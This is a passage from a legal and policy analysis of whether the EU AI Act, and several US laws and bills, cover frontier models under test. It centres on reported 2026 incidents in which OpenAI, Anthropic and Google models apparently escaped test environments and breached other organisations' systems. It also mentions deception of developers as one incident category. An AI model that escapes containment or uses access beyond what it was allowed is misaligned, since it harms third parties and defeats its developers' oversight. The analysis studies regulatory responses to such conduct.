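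Less is publicly known about Anthropic's incident. Reuters attributed the breaches of three organisations to "some of its Claude AI models", while Euronews later referred to one recent model. The lawyers who dispute the Commission's power assume that both incidents happened before the models were released.

### Does an escape end the exclusion?

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test. Küsters similarly thinks there was no clear channel for reporting the breach to the AI Office, because Article 2(8) exempts the test and Article 55(1)(c) binds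 only providers of models on the market.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. A Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

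The last sentence of Article 2(8) is the most obvious support for Uuk and the official, because it removes testing in real-world conditions from the exclusion. But it applies poorly to an accident. The definition covers only the testing of a system *for its intended purpose*, and OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the test environment. Recital 25 (AI Act Explorer) mentions real-world testing together with regulatory sandboxes, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of planned, supervised trials.

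Even if an escape did end the exclusion, the Commission would still need a provider with a duty under the Act. The official referred to an impact on the EU market, but the Act's test is whether a company has supplied a model for that market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, has raised the possibility of a model that enters the market "on its own", as MLex paraphrases him. But Article 3 requires a commercial supply, and a model's escape hardly counts as one.

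The Commission's own guidelines give it a better argument. It told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might amount to placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it affects the rights of people in the Union. The breach of Hugging Face affected customers in the Union, and if it exposed their personal data, it arguably affected their rights. This would explain why the Commission is interested in a test that escapes the laboratory but not in one that stays inside. However, the argument rests on recital 97 and the guidelines, neither of which can make a company a provider if Article 3 does not. It would also make a company a provider retroactively and by accident, when it thought it was running a test.

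The Commission also relies on the model's lifecycle. As Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission told the website Tech Policy Press that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate risks, including loss of control, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. This quite naturally covers an unreleased version of a model already on sale. Applying it to a wholly new model depends on the wide reading and raises the same difficulties.

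Finally, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company that sells a model in Europe has to assess that model's systemic risks, and an accident with an unrelated model seems unlikely to breach that duty. The argument is stronger if the test involved a version of a model on sale. It might also work against a company that has signed the Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, because the company's safety framework covers models in development and the accident may show that the framework was inadequate.

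A training decision may have led to the OpenAI incident. According to Zhang, security experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual behaviour in tests in May and June and let training continue, which built the behaviour into the model. If that account is right, an objection from a regulator would have been most useful during training, weeks before any outsider was harmed. The AI Office could not have used its formal powers then, because they began only on 2 August. On the narrow reading of the Act, it could not use them in the same situation today either, except through an older model.

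Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled whether, or how, the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. That seems accurate. The Commission has a good case if the models were versions of something already on sale in Europe, but a fairly weak one if they were new, and their escape does not strengthen it much.

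### What the Commission has done

On 31 July, officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information and had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. The AI Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August, and on 24 August it sent general requests for information to more than 30 companies.

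In early September the Commission said it was in contact with the companies and working on the issue with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. MLex reported that another incident involving OpenAI's models had just emerged, this one affecting a German website. Soares reports that the Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report, required under the Act, about an incident in May in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

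If the Commission regards that report as compulsory, it has already answered the main legal question by accepting that a duty in Article 55 applied to a model under test. This is consistent with its anonymous official's distinction between tests that stay contained and tests that escape containment, but it conflicts with Küsters's view that OpenAI had no clear channel for such a report. The Code of Practice gives signatories a channel, since it covers serious incidents over the model's whole lifecycle, but whether the Act required OpenAI to use it depends on whether Article 55 applied during testing.

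On 18 September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Euronews, experts at the October meeting of the Commission's scientific panel worried that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tend to drift further from what their developers intended.

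On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents both had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were separate from the general ones of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the incidents to October and adds that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether they had hit organisations based in the Union. Under the official's theory, whether they had might decide if the Act applies.

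Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission had not announced any proceedings by early December, and it has not publicly found that either company broke the law.

If the Commission opened proceedings, it could work towards a fine, and it would have to say which duty applied, to which model and from when. For a training run in progress, the choice of legal basis matters more than the outcome. A decision based on the escape and its effects in Europe would have little bearing on a run in which nothing leaves the company's servers. If the decision were instead based on a failure to assess risks during internal research, and the Court of Justice upheld it, every company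 training a model for the European market would have to assume that Article 55 binds it before release. The Commission is most likely to bring a case about a version of a model already on sale, because that is its strongest case, but such a case would settle neither point.

The companies could also settle by offering commitments on containing models under test, which the Commission could make binding. That would improve safety sooner than a lawsuit, but it would leave the meaning of Article 2(8) unresolved for the next company.

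### Proposals to change the Act

The Commission publicly maintains that it needs no new law. In September, a spokesperson was asked about a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow frontier development so that safety research can catch up. The spokesperson replied that the Union already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Virkkunen made the same point about the Act at a summit in Dublin in October.

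Several members of the European Parliament are less confident, though they want different things. Lagodinsky asked the Commission to clarify quickly how it interprets the exclusion for testing, and said its promise to look at each case separately does not provide enough legal certainty. If the exclusion does cover models that break out of a test, he thinks the Act needs updating, because the risk arises when a technology becomes available, not when a company releases it. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, believes the AI Office has the legal powers but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He also wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible conduct by companies, and new legislation on AI liability, since the Commission has withdrawn its proposed liability directive. Axel Voss, a German conservative, complains mainly about weak enforcement. Jahangir also reports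 that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

Scannell thinks the Act does not cover the incidents and is insufficient for frontier models. He told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that its strongest power is to fine. This understates the Commission's powers under Article 93, which lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But he has a point about models that have no European release to restrict.

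Küsters makes the most specific proposal. He wants the Commission to use the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that arise in tests before release. He also suggests an independent investigator, as in aviation, where investigators examine crashes of test flights as well as those of certified aircraft. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, would clarify what the Commission can require after an incident, which could include cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

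Nobody appears to have tabled an amendment yet. Guidance would be quicker, and for incident reports it might be enough, since companies that have signed the Code would probably comply. But guidance cannot create a duty that Article 2(8) excludes. Legislators who wanted to cover frontier models in testing or training would have to change at least three provisions:

- Article 2(8), so that the exclusion no longer applied to models above a certain size or to certain duties
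- Article 3(3), so that a company could be a provider before it placed a model on the market
- the last clause of Article 3(63), so that a model in development could count as a general-purpose AI model.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what the duties require during training. A duty to report incidents would change a run very little. A duty to assess risk at set points would give the AI Office something to enforce, and a standstill would give it control over when a run starts. The July 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to adoption, although its main purpose was to give companies more time. A law that added duties would probably take longer, and the models in question would be long out of date by then.

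Zhang expects legal systems to develop a category of "quasi-provider", a company that has not released a model but already has duties because of how it trains and tests the model. This would suit the Act well, because the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could define the category.

### American rules on internal use and development

Three American states already have laws that mention internal use or development. In September 2025 the governor of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. As enacted, it applies to anyone who has trained, *or has begun to train*, a model for which they have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations, including those for later retraining. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of its first large training run, without having sold anything. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual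 revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months. Kwon and Casper find that these duties leave much to the company's discretion. The law does not define when a company uses a model "extensively" internally. The state receives summaries but no test data, and cannot check the summaries independently. The law also protects employees who report problems, which may help more than the summaries. The state cannot stop or change a training run under this law, but it can penalise a company that breaks a promise in its own framework.

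SB 53 might not have required a report on the summer's incidents either. It gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but as enacted its definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A breach of another company's systems that injured nobody would have to fit one of the other categories, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The European Code of Practice is broader for this kind of accident because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and it gives a company five days to report them.

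New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, resembles the Californian law. In Kwon and Casper's comparison, it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires developers to register. Through registration, the state learns which companies to ask, but not what they are training. The act has no whistleblower protections and applies only in New York.

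Zhang reports that Illinois went further in July 2026 with an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act that lists "development" among the activities it covers. Yet, as in California, the main disclosures are due only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. The law affects training indirectly, through a yearly audit by an outside firm. An auditor could examine a completed run and, with luck, one still under way, but a yearly visit will miss most of what happens in a 90-day run.

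The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill, would let regulators request a developer's code, training data and parameters, which is more than any of the three states can do. But Kwon and Casper find that regulators could enforce the rules only after the developer released the system, and would already need to know which developer to investigate.

Members of Congress put forward three stronger proposals in late 2026, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI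 Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, much as models did in the summer's incidents.

| Rule | What it demands before release | Can it change a run in progress? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework, quarterly summaries on internal use, incident reports | No, except by holding a company to its own framework |
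| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration | No |
| Illinois, 2026 act | Yearly outside audit | Only indirectly |
| Federal bill of 2025 | Code, data and parameters on request | No, enforcement waits for release |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluations | Apparently not, though it could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release | Only through the threat of refusal |
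| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside the company | Yes, through limits on capability growth |

The state laws thus give companies duties for models they have not released, which European lawyers disagree about whether a law can do, but those duties amount to little more than reporting. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals that clearly covers a training run in progress, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. It also has an advantage over the Union's law because most of the companies and many of their data centres are in the United States.

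### Objections to covering training and testing

The oldest objection to changing the law is that it would limit freedom of research, which the legislators gave as a reason for the exclusions. A rule that applied from the start of every training run would cover thousands of small experiments that pose no danger to anyone.

A size threshold answers most of this objection. A university with 1,000 chips, running at the same speed and utilisation as the 100,000 in the earlier example, would need about eleven months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Very few academic groups will do so, and Article 2(6) could continue to exempt models built solely for science. A threshold works less well for research inside companies, where a basic experiment and the next product may share a run. But the EU already regulates research that is itself dangerous, for example through its directive on genetically modified micro-organisms.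 Kwon and Casper cite American nuclear plants, which have resident inspectors, and American drug trials, whose protocols the authorities see before the trials begin. The Commission's comparison with a virus supports the reformers better than it supports the Commission, because the rules for dangerous viruses apply in the laboratory, before any escape.

Another worry is that if a test that goes wrong brings a fine, a cautious lawyer may advise less safety testing, or less openness about it. Companies use these tests to look for dangerous abilities before release, often by giving a model more freedom than a customer would have. The risk is real, because OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before the public knew and may now face proceedings. Yet the unreported incident in May suggests that voluntary disclosure already misses some cases. Aviation also offers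 a partial solution here. Under European law, accident investigations aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame, and other authorities deal with liability. The AI Office would have to do both jobs or leave one to another body.

The cost would depend on the duty. Reporting a serious incident costs a frontier company almost nothing. Testing a model at set points during training costs more, but companies that have signed the Code have already promised to do it. A standstill could cost much more. If a chip costs $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, and a 45-day delay would cost about $216 million. Early notice would avoid much of this cost, but companies often change their plans, and each change might require a new notice. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would also have to grow to check compliance, at considerable public cost. Without those checks, the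 duties would mainly burden the companies that take them seriously.

The hardest objection to extending the Act to models in training is that most frontier training runs take place outside the Union. A rule for data centres in Europe would bind the French company Mistral AI but would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic when they train elsewhere, and it would give every developer a reason to train abroad. A rule for all training runs worldwide would require American companies to follow EU law for models that Europeans may never use, and the US government would surely object.

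There are two reasonable replies. The Union can tie the duty to companies that sell in Europe or plan to, as the Commission already does in its guidelines, but this would miss a newcomer that has not decided where to sell. The Union can also make a foreign company's conduct during development a condition of entering the market later, as it does for medicines. If a company tests a drug abroad and uses the results to apply for approval in the Union, the trial must have met principles equivalent to the European ones. Similarly, a model could not go on sale in Europe unless its developer had assessed the risks during training. This would work without inspectors in Texas, but it would influence a training run only through the company's expectations about selling in Europe later.

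The EU can justify jurisdiction over incidents that harm Europeans more easily than over training abroad. In competition law, the Court of Justice accepted in *Intel* (2017) that the Commission can act against conduct abroad that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union. A duty to contain and report models that breach European systems could rest on that principle. The principle is the best justification for acting on the summer's incidents, but it does not extend to training, because an ordinary pre-training run in California has no such effect while it lasts.

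Other laws seem to deal only partly with escaped models, though some would argue that they make changing the Act unnecessary. Recital 25 requires research to comply with applicable Union law. In California, a non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under the state's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The Union's directive on attacks against information systems deals with intentional offences, and a developer whose model misbehaves usually did not intend the attack. Gori points to a similar difficulty in the Union's new product liability directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. Liability law also applies only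 after somebody has suffered harm, and it gives authorities no reason to examine a model still in training.
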